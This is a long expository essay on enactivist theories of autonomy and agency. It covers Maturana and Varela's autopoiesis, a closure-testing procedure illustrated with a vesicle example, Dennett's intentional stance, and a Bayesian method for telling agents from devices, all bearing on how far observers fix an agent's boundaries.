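# Enactivist accounts of autonomous agency and the observer's part in drawing an agent's boundaries

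## Agents, autonomy and observers in enactive thought

Enactivism is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science that explain the mind through the activity of living bodies. Enactivists hold that cognition is something an organism does as it interacts with its surroundings, and that through this interaction some things come to matter to it as food or as danger. They reject the more familiar view that a brain takes in information about the world, builds an internal model of it and computes a response. Their theory needs an account of what an organism is, where it ends, and what turns its movements into actions. This account starts from the idea that living things produce and maintain themselves. Yet many enactivists also hold that a scientist who identifies an agent has contributed to the result by choosing what to look at and what terms to describe it in. The size of that contribution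 has been disputed since the biological work that enactivism grew out of.

### From cell biology to a theory of mind

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela tried to say what all living things have in common. Barandiaran (2003), in *Resumen y comentarios a El Árbol del Conocimiento*, recounts that they proposed a single kind of organisation instead of the usual list of properties, and that they worked in the tradition of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and animals. Varela later carried these ideas into psychology and philosophy. In 1991 he published *The Embodied Mind* with the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* traces the term "enaction" to this book. Enactivism also had sources outside biology. Thompson, in *The Enactive Approach*, lists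 Merleau-Ponty's philosophy of the lived body and a Buddhist doctrine that cognition and its objects depend on each other. That doctrine probably helps explain why enactivists are more willing than most scientists to doubt that a knower can be wholly separate from what is known.

Enactivism now covers several positions. Sensorimotor enactivists mainly study perception, which they explain by the perceiver's practical knowledge of how sensations change with movement. Radical enactivists, chiefly Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, argue that the simplest minds have no representational content. The dispute over observers concerns the original version, because its defenders base their theory of mind on a theory of how living systems set themselves apart from everything else. Thompson, Ezequiel Di Paolo and others have extended this version, which some writers call "autopoietic" enactivism and others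 call "autonomist".

In *Living systems*, Villalobos and Ward compare Maturana's "autopoietic approach" with the enactive one and find that the two disagree over whether biologists should speak of purpose, agency and value at all. This disagreement matters here because the best-known statements about the observer are Maturana's, and later enactivists inherited them without always sharing his conclusions.

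### The bacterium and the sugar

The stock example in this literature is a bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient. Cummins (2014), in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, points out that the example requires only a sensor for the local concentration of sugar, a means of locomotion with a directed and an undirected mode, and a probabilistic link between the slope of the gradient and the switch from one mode to the other. The cell swims in a line, then tumbles and sets off in a new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration is rising, so runs towards the sugar last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts up the gradient without a map of where the sugar lies. Cummins notes that real bacteria are more complicated and much more social, and he calls the simplified cell the "central myth" of the enactive approach, meaning a story that shapes many of its discussions.

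Chemical reactions inside a cell produce the molecules that make up the cell, including those of its membrane. The membrane keeps the reacting molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue. Maturana and Varela named this kind of organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "produce". *Biology of Language* (Maturana, 1978) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components. These components interact to keep the network running, and they form a boundary that makes the network a unit in the space where they exist. The definition does not specify what the components are made of. Maturana separates a system's *organisation*, the relations that make it a system of a certain class, from its *structure*, the actual components and relations that realise the organisation at a given moment. A cell can replace its molecules and remain the same cell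 as long as its organisation persists. A cell that loses its organisation has disintegrated, even if its molecules remain.

Varela generalised the idea in 1979 so that it could apply to a nervous system or an immune system as well as to a cell. As in a cell, each process in a network with organisational closure (many authors say "operational closure") depends on others in the network and helps to enable others in it. A system with this property is *autonomous* in the enactive sense, and Thompson and Di Paolo add that its processes must be precarious, which means that they would run down without the network. The *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* glosses autonomy as "self-law" and contrasts it with control from outside. A bacterium that a biologist keeps in a dish and feeds on a schedule is still autonomous in this sense, because the term implies nothing about human supervision.

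*Agency* means acting on an environment according to goals or norms. Cummins notes that some enactivists use "autonomy" and "agency" almost as synonyms, while others add further conditions for agency. The best known are the three that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009. Cummins wants to keep the two concepts separate. A flame or a tornado, for example, sustains itself for a time and has some claim to be an individual, but it does not strive for anything.

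Enactivists call the bacterium's dealings with sugar *sense-making*. Sucrose is food only because some organisms can metabolize it, though its chemical properties don't depend on them. Thompson likewise argues that sucrose attracts the cell and heavy metals repel it partly because of their chemistry and partly because of what the cell must do to maintain itself. In its minimal use, sense-making means that an autonomous system regulates its relation to its surroundings according to how they could affect its survival. Some authors also include concern, evaluation and a point of view, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these richer uses as the contentious ones.

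Whether sucrose is food depends on the bacterium, but it does not follow that it also depends on the biologist. If there were no biologists, sucrose would still, on the face of it, keep bacteria alive. The two kinds of dependence are easy to confuse because enactivists often describe the organism in words that fit the scientist equally well. When Varela first wrote of sense-making in print, for example, he said that order exists "relative to somebody or some being who takes such a stance towards it", which could describe either a bacterium or a biologist.

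### The submarine pilot

Maturana (1970) wrote in *Biology of Cognition*, "Anything said is said by an observer", and he repeated the sentence, with small changes, for years. For Maturana, an observer is a human being who can make distinctions and so specify something as an entity separate from its background. He calls this entity a unity and holds that its properties are the ones that the act of distinction assigns to it, so anyone who points to a property is already relying on an observer's distinction.

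Maturana's 1978 illustration was a pilot landing in fog. When his wife and friends congratulate him on the landing, he is surprised and answers that he only kept a set of instrument readings in a certain sequence. Maturana and Varela later replaced the pilot with a man who has spent his whole life inside a submarine, and this is the version people remember. The man watches dials and pulls levers to keep the readings in the relations he has learned. People on the shore see the submarine pass through a reef and surface, and they radio their compliments on his manoeuvres. He has no idea what they mean, because his world contains dials and levers but no reefs or submarine.

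Rohde and Stewart (2008), in *Ascriptional and ‘genuine’ autonomy*, take the story to illustrate how a biologist's point of view differs from the organism's. The same difference applies to the bacterium. Within the cell, there are changes at a receptor and in a motor. The biologist, who sees both the cell and the sugar, relates the two and says that the cell is looking for food. Maturana accepts that description as long as nobody mistakes it for an account of what drives the cell from moment to moment. He objects to treating a relation that only an outsider can see as a representation or purpose inside the organism with a causal role.

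The story supports less than some people use it to argue. A submarine on the wrong course will strike the reef even if nobody on the shore has the concept of a reef, and Maturana himself says that the plane's internal workings amount to a flight only if its structure matches that of its medium. The pilot is also a person with aims and a point of view, so a story about him cannot settle whether a cell has either.

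Rohde and Stewart find a more general doctrine, *constructivism*, behind the example. Constructivists hold that an organism gives rise to its own objects and their meaning through its needs and the history of its engagement with its surroundings. They deny that the world comes already divided into objects and facts that the organism then tries to copy. Scientists are organisms too, so the same must hold of science. Maturana compares the scientist to a pharmacologist who can identify a hormone only by the changes it brings about in a female rabbit. The changes look nothing like the hormone, but the test still works. He thinks human observers can likewise identify anything only by the changes it brings about in themselves. He still requires a scientific explanation to yield predictions that a standard observer can check, so he is not saying that anything goes.

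In an exchange below Thompson's essay, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini objects that talk of "bringing forth" a world sounds either like idealism or like a confusion of the external world with internal representations of it. Thompson replies that he means neither, and that a system helps to constitute its world roughly as a species helps to constitute its niche. This reply works for a bacterium and its food, but it does not yet cover a biologist observing a bacterium, where the thing supposedly brought forth is the agent itself.

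### Three claims about the observer

Much of the difficulty comes from running together three claims of very different strength.

The *selection claim* is that an observer chooses which system to study, and at what scale. Hardly anyone denies this. Thompson accepts that the choice of processes is "more or less arbitrary" and depends on the scientist's history, goals, tools and methods, but he insists that any closure she then finds among those processes is not arbitrary. Similarly, a geologist who chooses which valley to map does not create the valley. The claim becomes troubling only if different choices lead to conflicting verdicts about the same creature and there is no reason to prefer one verdict over another.

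According to the *description claim*, words such as "function" and "goal" belong to what an observer says about a system and pick out nothing in the system's own operation. Maturana and Varela defended this claim in *Dispensability of Teleonomy*, where they argue that notions of purpose are unnecessary for understanding how living things are organised. Cummins quotes a passage in which they call living systems "purposeless". Maturana goes further, saying that a system whose changes follow from its own structure cannot make a mistake. An observer speaks of error when the system fails to do what the observer expected. Similarly, he says that someone who cannot predict what a system will do projects that uncertainty onto it and says that it must choose.

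Enactivists disagree on this point. The philosopher Hans Jonas, on whom Varela drew heavily in later work, objected that organisms are not machines, since food continually replaces an organism's parts as well as fuelling it. On this view the cell's need for sugar is a fact about the cell, and enactivists such as Thompson and Di Paolo credit organisms with norms and purposes of their own. Cummins takes Varela's later reliance on Jonas as a sign that Maturana and Jonas do not fundamentally disagree, and attributes the tension between them to an occasional failure to distinguish a system's operation from its description. That reading seems too generous, because if a bacterium has norms of its own, it can fail by those norms, and Maturana's account of error does not allow for that.

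The *no-fact claim*, the last and strongest, is that without an observer there is no fact about whether something is an agent. Maturana's text supports it in its most general form. He writes that an entity does not exist unless someone performs the distinction that specifies it. Ernst von Glasersfeld, a leading constructivist, reads him the same way in *Distinguishing the Observer*, as allowing only the realities that an observer's distinctions bring forth. But in this form the claim covers stones and planets as much as agents, so it gives no reason to think that agency depends on observers more than mass does. That narrower thesis needs an argument about agency in particular, and Cummins offers the beginnings of one. He argues that an observer can ascribe autonomy disinterestedly, but that ascribing agency means taking sides, because it treats some of the system's relations to its surroundings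 as having value.

These claims can be held separately. One can grant that observers select systems and still hold that some of those systems are agents whether or not anyone selects them. One can also accept an independent physical world, as some enactivists explicitly do, and still doubt that it contains any fact about which parts of it are agents. Evidence therefore has to be assessed separately for each claim. If two biologists draw different boundaries around the same animal, this supports the claim that observers select systems. It supports the claim that there is no fact about which systems are agents only if neither boundary is better supported than the other.

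The matter is a puzzle, and more than a disagreement between schools, because enactivists seem committed to saying both that agents mark themselves off from their environment and that observers mark them off. Di Paolo and his co-authors write that organisms "actively and continuously produce a distinction between themselves and their environment". Maturana says that autopoietic systems realise their own boundaries, but a few pages earlier he says that an observer's act of distinction specifies any unity, and a few pages later that a closed system has an inside and an outside only for whoever beholds it.

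The problem is harder because, as Maturana (1978) writes in *Cognition*, "We are observers and living systems", and whatever holds of living systems holds of observers. If a living system exists as a unity only because some observer distinguishes it, then someone must also have distinguished the observer. Maturana answers that observers never exist alone, since each requires at least one other with whom to share a language. But the other observer is also a living system, so the same question arises again. Maturana regards this circle as harmless. A response that assumes less is to distinguish two senses of "marking off". The cell separates itself physically, by maintaining a membrane and the reactions that depend on it, while the scientist separates it in thought, by drawing a line around it. The two statements then no longer conflict, provided the scientist can find out whether her line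 follows the cell's.

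## How a closed network of processes picks out a system

To check whether the boundary she draws around a cell matches the cell's own, a scientist needs some feature of the cell that shows which processes belong to it. Varela (1979) proposed organisational closure as this feature in *Principles of Biological Autonomy*. Di Paolo and Thompson turned his definition into a procedure that a scientist could follow in a laboratory.

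### Varela's definition

The *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* reproduces the definition, which sets two conditions on the processes of an autonomous system. They must form a network in which they "recursively depend on each other" for their generation and realisation, and together they must make the system a single whole that is "recognizable in the space (domain) in which the processes exist".

Thompson (2007), in *Mind in Life*, stresses that these relations hold between processes, such as metabolic reactions or the firing of neurons, and not between static things. An arch does not qualify, even though its stones hold one another up, because the stones are not doing anything that could stop. "Generation" refers to how a process comes about, and "realisation" refers to its running as part of the network. The dependence is recursive when it forms a circle, so that tracing what a process depends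 on, and what that depends on in turn, can lead back to the same process.

The clause about recognition brings in the observer. A domain is the kind of process in which a system exists, and two events that look alike in one domain can differ in another. Cummins points to Varela's example of two running animals that collide by accident. Varela says the collision is not a biological phenomenon, even if it has biological consequences, whereas bodily contact in courtship is. A physicist who records only masses and speeds cannot describe that difference.

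Varela applies the same thought to boundaries. He writes that an observer properly recognises an autopoietic system only if he draws its limits in the domain in which the system itself sets them. Someone who knows only the weight of a bacterial culture, for example, has no means of drawing a boundary around each bacterium.

The word "recognizable" need not make autonomy depend on anyone recognising it, since a coin at the bottom of the sea is recognisable as a coin while nobody is looking at it. Later restatements leave the word out. In 1981 Varela wrote of a network that specifies its boundaries "as a cleavage from the background", and Thompson writes of processes that constitute a unity "in whatever domain they exist". Thompson adds a third condition, that the processes determine how the system can interact with its environment. Neither version mentions an observer, but a scientist applying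 either one must first choose a domain.

### From the definition to a procedure

Di Paolo and Thompson describe their procedure in the handbook chapter *The Enactive Approach*. A scientist lists the processes that interest her, then intervenes in them one at a time and watches what happens to the rest. An intervention has only a *contextual* effect if another process changes but continues, and it reveals an *enabling condition* if another process stops. For example, turning up a thermostat makes the room warmer but something still regulates its temperature, whereas unplugging the air conditioner ends the regulation. She records each enabling condition as an arrow, here from the running of the air conditioner to the regulation of temperature.

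She then looks for a group of processes in which every member receives an arrow from another member and sends one to another member. Such a group has organisational closure. In a cell, arrows run in both directions between the membrane and the metabolic reactions, because each depends on the other.

Closure alone is too easy to achieve. Di Paolo and Thompson mention cellular automata, grids of squares whose states depend on their neighbours' states. When such a grid is in equilibrium, each square keeps its state because the others keep theirs, and the dependencies form a closed network even though nothing in the grid resembles an organism. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore add precariousness, the condition that each process would run down without the network's support. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) have since distinguished systemic, processual and thermodynamic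 fragility, using a moving pattern in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, as a toy model. The condition in Di Paolo and Thompson's handbook chapter seems closest to processual fragility because it is about individual processes.

### A worked example

Suppose a chemist keeps a vesicle, a droplet with a fatty membrane around it, in a dish of water. She lists six processes and uses interventions to find out what each one depends on.

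| Process | What happens | What it stops without |
|---|---|---|
| Lamplight | A lamp shines on the dish | Nothing else on the list |
| Fuel-making | Pigments inside the vesicle use the light to make a fuel | Lamplight; membrane repair (without it the pigments leak out) |
| Catalyst-making | Reactions inside the vesicle use the fuel to build a catalyst | Fuel-making |
| Membrane repair | New fatty molecules, which the catalyst makes from raw material, fill gaps in the membrane | Catalyst-making |
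| Crust growth | Waste from fuel-making settles on the dish | Fuel-making |
| Stirring | A paddle moves the water, which speeds up fuel-making | Nothing else on the list |

Fuel-making, catalyst-making and membrane repair form a closed network in the vesicle. Lamplight enables this network without depending on it, just as sunlight enables photosynthesis without depending on plants. Crust growth depends on the network but does not enable any process in it. Stirring has only a contextual effect. If the three processes in the network would also run down without its support, the vesicle is autonomous in the enactive sense.

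Adding processes to the list would not undo this result. The chemist might discover that making the catalyst also depends on a seventh process inside the vesicle, which itself needs fuel. The closed network would then be larger than she thought, but the original loop would remain. Di Paolo and Thompson hold that closure is not arbitrary in this sense.

Their condition is too weak, however. A second vesicle could live on the waste from the first and have a closed loop of its own. Every process in the two loops would then receive an arrow from another process in them and send an arrow to another, so the two vesicles together would count as one closed network, even though the first would carry on if the second died. Varela's phrase about processes that depend *on each other* suggests a stricter condition, that one can get from any process in the network to any other by following the arrows.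 Mathematicians call such a network strongly connected. Any diagram of arrows divides into its largest strongly connected parts in exactly one way, so once the chemist has fixed her list and her arrows, she has no further choice about what those parts are.

She does choose how finely to divide the processes, and her choice can change whether she finds closure. If she enters everything inside the vesicle as a single process called "metabolism", the loop disappears into one entry and she finds no closure. Di Paolo and Thompson allow for this kind of mistake, noting that a scientist who ignores the membrane would probably miss the closure of a cell. A coarse list can also make closure appear where there is none. If she enters lamplight and crust growth as one process, "activity in the dish", she will find a loop, because fuel-making needs the light and the crust needs the waste from fuel-making.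 Yet the lamp does not depend on the vesicle. She can expose the error by separating the two processes again and observing that the lamp stays on when fuel-making stops. Adding processes to the list therefore does not undo closure she has already found, but lumping them together can hide closure or falsely suggest it. When a coarse and a fine list disagree, further experiments can show which is wrong.

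The length of the experiment matters too. Suppose the membrane lasts about six hours without repair. If the chemist blocks membrane repair and watches for ten minutes, fuel-making continues, so she draws no arrow and finds no loop. If she watches for a day, the pigments leak out, fuel-making stops and the loop appears. These results are consistent, since fuel-making can survive ten minutes without membrane repair but not a day. Always choosing the longest span would not solve the problem because, as Di Paolo and Thompson point out, every material process is precarious if one waits long enough. It is more informative to compare the six hours that the membrane lasts by itself with the weeks that it lasts as part of a working vesicle. Both durations are facts about the chemistry and do not depend on how long the chemist watches.

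Over several months the loop may grow. The chemist replaces the bulb only while the vesicle is alive, so the lamplight comes to depend on fuel-making, and the lamp and the chemist's decisions join the network. Few people would say she has become part of the vesicle. Varela's reference to a domain gives a reason not to, because if the domain is chemical reactions, a decision to buy a bulb falls outside it. But the observer picks the domain, and an observer who studied laboratories as social systems could reasonably pick another. The small chemical loop remains closed whichever domain the observer picks.

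An observer must also decide how slow a process has to be to count as stopped. Di Paolo and Thompson say that without a membrane the reactions in a cell would run "at a much different rate or not at all". By their own distinction, a different rate is a contextual effect and only "not at all" reveals an enabling condition. Real processes often nearly stop without stopping completely, so applying the distinction requires a threshold. Where the rate falls steeply, as it does for most reactions in a burst cell, any sensible threshold gives the same answer.

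### What precariousness adds

Di Paolo and Thompson argue that precariousness adds a condition that the arrows don't already include. An arrow means that one process stops when another stops, but this holds only in given circumstances, and removing the whole network changes those circumstances. Suppose, for example, that the chemist adds ready-made membrane molecules to the vesicle's water, and that waste from fuel-making destroys them as fast as she adds them. If she blocks only catalyst-making, the membrane breaks up, because the waste keeps forming for a while and destroys the added molecules before they reach it. Membrane repair therefore depends on catalyst-making. But if she shuts down both fuel-making and catalyst-making, the waste clears and the added molecules patch the membrane without help from the vesicle. In this case membrane repair is part of the closed loop but is not precarious,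 so the vesicle does not count as autonomous.

In this example the verdict changes because the water is different. The chemist has kept the same list, time span and domain. So not every change of verdict shows the observer's influence.

Di Paolo and Thompson also write that a precarious process must stop without the rest of the network, "whatever the complex configuration of enabling conditions". This condition makes better sense if it covers only the circumstances that would actually follow if the network were lost. If it covered every possible circumstance, hardly any process in a cell would qualify. For example, biochemists can keep protein synthesis going for hours in an extract of broken cells by supplying the right materials.

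A computer simulation of the vesicle could reproduce every arrow in the table, but Di Paolo and Thompson deny that it would be autonomous, just as a model of a river is not a river. The simulated membrane "decays" only because the computer keeps applying a rule that subtracts from a number, and what keeps the computer running lies outside the simulated loop. They also claim that precariousness is not a positive property and that no functional description can fully capture it. This claim is hard to reconcile with their description of the procedure as "entirely operational", because a scientist can observe that a process stops when its support disappears. They can exclude the simulation without that claim by asking which physical processes depend on which.

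### Autonomous and input-driven descriptions

Even when a system passes the test, nobody has to describe it as autonomous. Goguen and Varela (1991), in *Systems and Distinctions; Duality and Complementarity*, start by observing that the world does not come neatly divided into systems and environments. People divide it for their own purposes, and the same person may be interested in a cell at one time and the postal system at another.

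In passages quoted in the *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, Varela treats autonomy and control as complementary ways to describe a system once an observer has picked it out, and says that the choice depends on the observer's needs. An observer who describes a system as autonomous looks at its identity, the disturbances it undergoes and how it compensates for them. An observer who describes it in terms of control looks at its inputs, outputs and transitions between states. This second observer decides where the inputs enter and the outputs leave, and so decides what belongs to the system.

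Suppose a manufacturer wants the vesicle's crust as a coating for metal. She treats lamplight as the input and crust as the output, and she adjusts the lamp until the crust grows at the rate she wants. Her description is true and useful without mentioning that the vesicle maintains itself. But if she switches the lamp off for two days, the membrane breaks up, and no amount of light will bring the crust back. A table that pairs each level of light with a rate of growth would not predict this. She can improve her model by adding a variable for the state of the membrane and its dependence on fuel, but this builds part of the closed loop into it. The loop constrains any adequate model of the vesicle, whatever the modeller calls it.

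Thompson calls system, autonomy and heteronomy, his word for control from outside, "heuristic notions". He says that what counts as the system, "and hence whether it is autonomous or heteronomous", depends on context and interests. Interests determine which system is in question, and the judgment about autonomy then applies to that system, so Thompson does not make autonomy itself relative, though he may appear to. He argues that someone who switches to a control description is now discussing a different system. For example, a biologist who studies the nervous system as a network of neurons can call it autonomous. If she then describes it as an organ that guides movement, the system in question is the whole organism, of which the nervous system is one component, so her two descriptions do not conflict.

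This reply fits the manufacturer less well, since she would surely insist that she is still talking about the vesicle. A simpler reason to deny that autonomy is relative is that the two descriptions are not equally available. Thompson says that one can always take a control perspective on a system, but he does not say that one can always take an autonomy perspective. One of his examples, a cash machine, shows why. A person can decide to see the machine as autonomous, but paying out money does not rebuild the circuits that pay it out, whatever her interests are. She could find a loop by adding the bank, its customers and its repair staff to the processes she considers, but that loop would belong to the bank's whole operation, of which the machine is only a part.

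In the introduction to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana recalls looking for a language that "retained autonomy as a feature of the system or entity specified by the description". On this wording, a description specifies which system is under discussion, and autonomy is a feature of that system. The vesicle example supports this view, provided the description also specifies the grain, time span and domain. Someone who says only "this droplet is autonomous" leaves out these details, which another scientist would need to check the claim.

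### Why a closed network has no fixed edge

The nervous system is a harder case than the vesicle because its activity passes through muscles, sense organs and the outside world before it returns as sensation. Critics therefore doubt that it can be closed. Thompson answers that any change in one neuron's activity changes the activity of others, either directly through a synapse or indirectly through whatever lies between, and that the network closes "regardless of intervening elements". But if a scientist counts the intervening muscles and movements as processes, the loop runs through them. To keep the loop inside the nervous system, she has to decide in advance to treat them as mere links. Thompson's argument also shows only that neurons change one another's activity in circles. The later, stricter procedure requires that a process stop, so it would need evidence that neurons keep one another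 going.

The difficulty is general, because a diagram of arrows shows which processes belong together but not where they happen. Varela had reason to leave location out, because autopoiesis requires a system to produce its components and to have a boundary in something like physical space, and he thought these requirements did not suit animal societies or human institutions. Thompson gives the example of an insect colony, whose members form an autonomous network with a social and territorial boundary but no material one.

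In a cell, the procedure includes the membrane as one process among others, because it both supports the metabolism and depends on it. The membrane separates an inside from an outside, but it doesn't mark the limits of the closed network. Food and waste cross it, and a process outside it can belong to the network. Suppose that the crust in the chemist's dish anchors the vesicle, which would otherwise wash down a drain. Crust growth now enables fuel-making as well as depending on it, so it joins the network even though the crust is outside the vesicle. Di Paolo and Thompson accept a similar consequence for animals when they allow that a living body may include more than its biochemical and physiological processes.

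Thompson contrasts Varela's approach, which starts from relations between processes, with that of Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno, which starts from energy and matter. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno define *basic autonomy* as a system's capacity to manage the flow of matter and energy through it so that it can control both its own construction and its exchanges with the environment. They argue that a physical system can do this only if it has a semipermeable active boundary, catalysts, and some means of storing and transferring energy, such as the molecule ATP in living cells. Such a system has a definite boundary because of these physical requirements, not because of closure.

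Because a living body has no fixed edge, enactivists have come to picture it in two ways. One view treats an organism as a unity that sets itself apart from its surroundings. The other, which owes more to Jonas, treats it as continuous with its surroundings but distinguishing itself by how it is oriented within them, as when a bacterium swims towards sugar. Di Paolo has moved towards the second view. In 2018 he revised the traditional diagram of autopoiesis, an arrow bent into a circle, to show a body that keeps renewing itself through exchange with its environment.

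Maturana's distinction between organisation and structure removes much of the conflict. A living thing's organisation is closed, but its structure is open, since it would soon run down if it took in no matter or energy. Thompson likewise insists that an autonomous system constantly exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. The two pictures therefore conflict only when someone takes a closed organisation to imply a sealed body, or an open body to imply that there is no particular system there.

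Because real bodies are messy, some enactivists draw the stronger conclusion that no single description of an organism can be authoritative. An animal contains many networks that could count as closed, including its cells, its immune system and perhaps some of its habits, such as the way an infant coordinates sucking, swallowing and breathing. These networks overlap, run at different speeds and can combine. In *The Creative Circle*, Varela describes algae and fungi that sustain each other as a lichen, and suggests that some of the organelles inside modern cells were once autonomous units. A biologist who counts the lichen as one system and another who counts the alga and the fungus as two need not disagree about which processes depend on which. The question "where does the organism end?" may therefore have several correct answers, but an answer can still be wrong about the network it concerns.

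It can also be unclear what belongs to a single network. Laboratory mice raised without gut bacteria survive if they get a suitable diet, so in a sterile cage the bacteria merely alter how the mouse's body works. Outside the cage, where food is less reliable and infections are common, losing the bacteria might well be fatal, in which case a biologist would have to count them as an enabling condition. Since the bacteria also depend on the mouse, they would then belong to its closed network in the field but not in the cage. Between these extremes, whether they belong depends partly on how the mouse lives and partly on how far its processes must decline before the biologist counts them as having stopped.

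## Judging agency from behaviour with the intentional stance

Most people who call something an agent have watched what it does and found that talk of goals helps them predict what it will do next. They have not looked for a closed network of processes inside it. Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, built a theory of belief and desire on this practice. Under his theory, even a thermostat can have beliefs and desires, although it does not maintain itself as a cell does.

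### Three stances

Dennett calls a strategy for predicting a system a *stance*. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a system will do from what it is made of and the laws of nature. Physicists do this, and so does a cook who knows what happens to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone could predict a thermostat this way by working out how far a metal strip bends at each temperature and when it touches a contact.

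Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores what a system is made of and assumes that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The assumption fails if the clock breaks or is filled with liquid helium, and then its behaviour can be predicted only from physics. Dennett applies the design stance to hearts and kidneys as well as to machines.

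An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats a system as a rational agent. She works out which beliefs the system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. She predicts that it will act to further those desires given those beliefs. Dennett's rule is to attribute belief in the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. For people, the most basic desires include survival, food and the absence of pain. The observer assumes perfect rationality at first and lowers her estimate when she has to.

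The intentional stance works on people nearly all the time, and on most other mammals and chess computers. Dennett extends it to clams, and to a thermostat that turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. For him, a system is a true believer if the stance predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously". An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. Lightning probably fails the second half of the test, because that remark contains almost everything anyone could predict from its wants.

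Dennett presents his view as a middle way between realism and interpretationism. Realists think that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal matter that observers can only guess at from outside. Interpretationists think that it is more like having talent, which depends partly on the observer's interests. Dennett holds that belief is perfectly objective but can be discerned only by adopting the predictive strategy. This seems to combine two incompatible views, and he returned to the problem ten years later.

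### Chosen stances and real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) prints six frames of 900 dots each. One program made them all by printing five black bars on a white background and then adding varying amounts of random noise. Any frame can be sent to someone else by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. The cleanest frame takes fewer bits to send as the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. Ten bits can identify any one of the 900 dots, so nine wrong dots would take about 90 bits, and the rule a few more. The noisiest frame has so many exceptions that using the rule saves nothing.

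Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A pattern can therefore be real even if some observers can't see it. People see the bars in the image at once, but few would notice them if the same data were written as hexadecimal digits. Expert chess players see patterns in real games that novices cannot yet see. They can remember a position from a real game at a glance, but lose most of this advantage over novices when the same pieces are placed at random.

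For agency, this means an observer chooses whether to take the intentional stance but not whether it will work. Physics would not make the stance redundant either. *The intentional stance*, a page at Lancaster University, quotes a passage in which Dennett compares a human's prediction with the physical paths that a Martian has charted. Even with its charts, a Martian without the idea of belief and desire would marvel that the human's prediction came true.

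Dennett calls his position "mild realism". It is compatible with the claim that observers select systems, but it conflicts with the claim that there are no facts about agency without an observer. A description in terms of goals either is or is not shorter than a list of movements, even if nobody has written either down. But Dennett's criterion allows two patterns to be real in the same data. A thermostat's behaviour may have one short description in terms of wants and another in terms of bending metal, and the criterion does not single out either as the truth about what the thermostat is.

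Dennett's observer must already have picked out an object before she takes any of these stances. He describes a frame as a window on a larger world of data, and somebody has to place the window. A thermostat could be just the metal strip and the switch, in which case its input is temperature and its output is switching. If the system includes the boiler, its output is heat. If it also includes the room, the temperature is internal, and an observer sees a room that stays warm whatever the weather. The intentional stance predicts all three well. It would predict the left half of a dog badly, so poor predictions can count against a boundary. But Dennett offers no procedure for finding boundaries, whereas Di Paolo and Thompson offer one for closed networks.

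### Calculating the probability of an agent

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They assume "a clearly identified system" that receives an input and returns an output at each step, and they leave the design stance aside. A *device* is a system that an observer describes by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is one that she describes by what it is trying to maximise, the world it acts in and a small chance that it will fail to take the best action.

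The observer draws up one list of device models and one list of agent models. Within each list she gives every model a weight, so that the weights add up to one. She then multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gives to the observed outputs, given the inputs, and adds up the results for each list. Call the two totals M_device and M_agent. If she thought beforehand that a device and an agent were equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

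P(agent | history) = M_agent / (M_device + M_agent).

Suppose a small robot has a lamp to its left or right at each step and moves towards the lamp ten times in a row. An engineer and a zoologist both consider two possible agents, one that wants light and one that wants darkness, and give each a weight of one half. Each agent makes the wrong move one time in ten. Both observers also consider two possible devices, one with a reflex that turns it towards light, again with one error in ten, and one that moves at random. The engineer has built many light-following reflexes and gives the reflex a weight of 0.9, while the zoologist has never seen one and gives it 0.01.

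| Observer | Weight on the reflex | M_device | M_agent | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.9 | 0.314 | 0.174 | 36% |
| Zoologist | 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.174 | 98% |

The history has a probability of 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, whether the robot is a light-seeking agent or works by reflex. If it moves at random, the probability is less than one in a thousand. The two observers saw the same moves and applied the same formula, but they disagree because they started with different expectations about devices. Watching the robot approach the lamp another hundred times would not resolve their disagreement, since an agent and a reflex would produce exactly the same moves.

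A barrier in front of the lamp could bring the two observers to agree. Suppose the robot makes three moves away from the light to get round it. An agent that wants light and can plan would make each move with a probability of 0.9, whereas a robot with only the reflex would make each one by error, with a probability of 0.1. Both observers now put the probability of an agent above 99%. The engineer could still resist by adding the hypothesis that the robot is a device with a special rule for barriers, but she would have to explain why she gave it no weight before.

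Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The method compared two explanations of the triangle's movement. It could be an agent, with the goal of reaching one of the balloons, or a device, which chose a direction by a fixed rule based on what was in front of it and which way it had last moved. There are about 280 trillion such rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by about 940 to one. It also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that it could have reached in 36, because the route was so hard that completing it even inefficiently was good evidence of a goal.

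Other results depended more heavily on the observer's lists. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned off towards another. A device explained this path far better than an agent if the observer allowed only agents that keep the same goal, but the reverse was true once she allowed agents to change goals. In another run the triangle followed the walls, and the calculation favoured a device. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but no agent on their list could have had that aim because the list of goals contained only balloons.

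The probability also compares only the two lists with each other, so a list can get a high probability even if it explains the moves poorly. For a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92% probability of a device. Yet a model that gave each of the four directions an equal chance at every step would have fitted the moves slightly better than either list as a whole.

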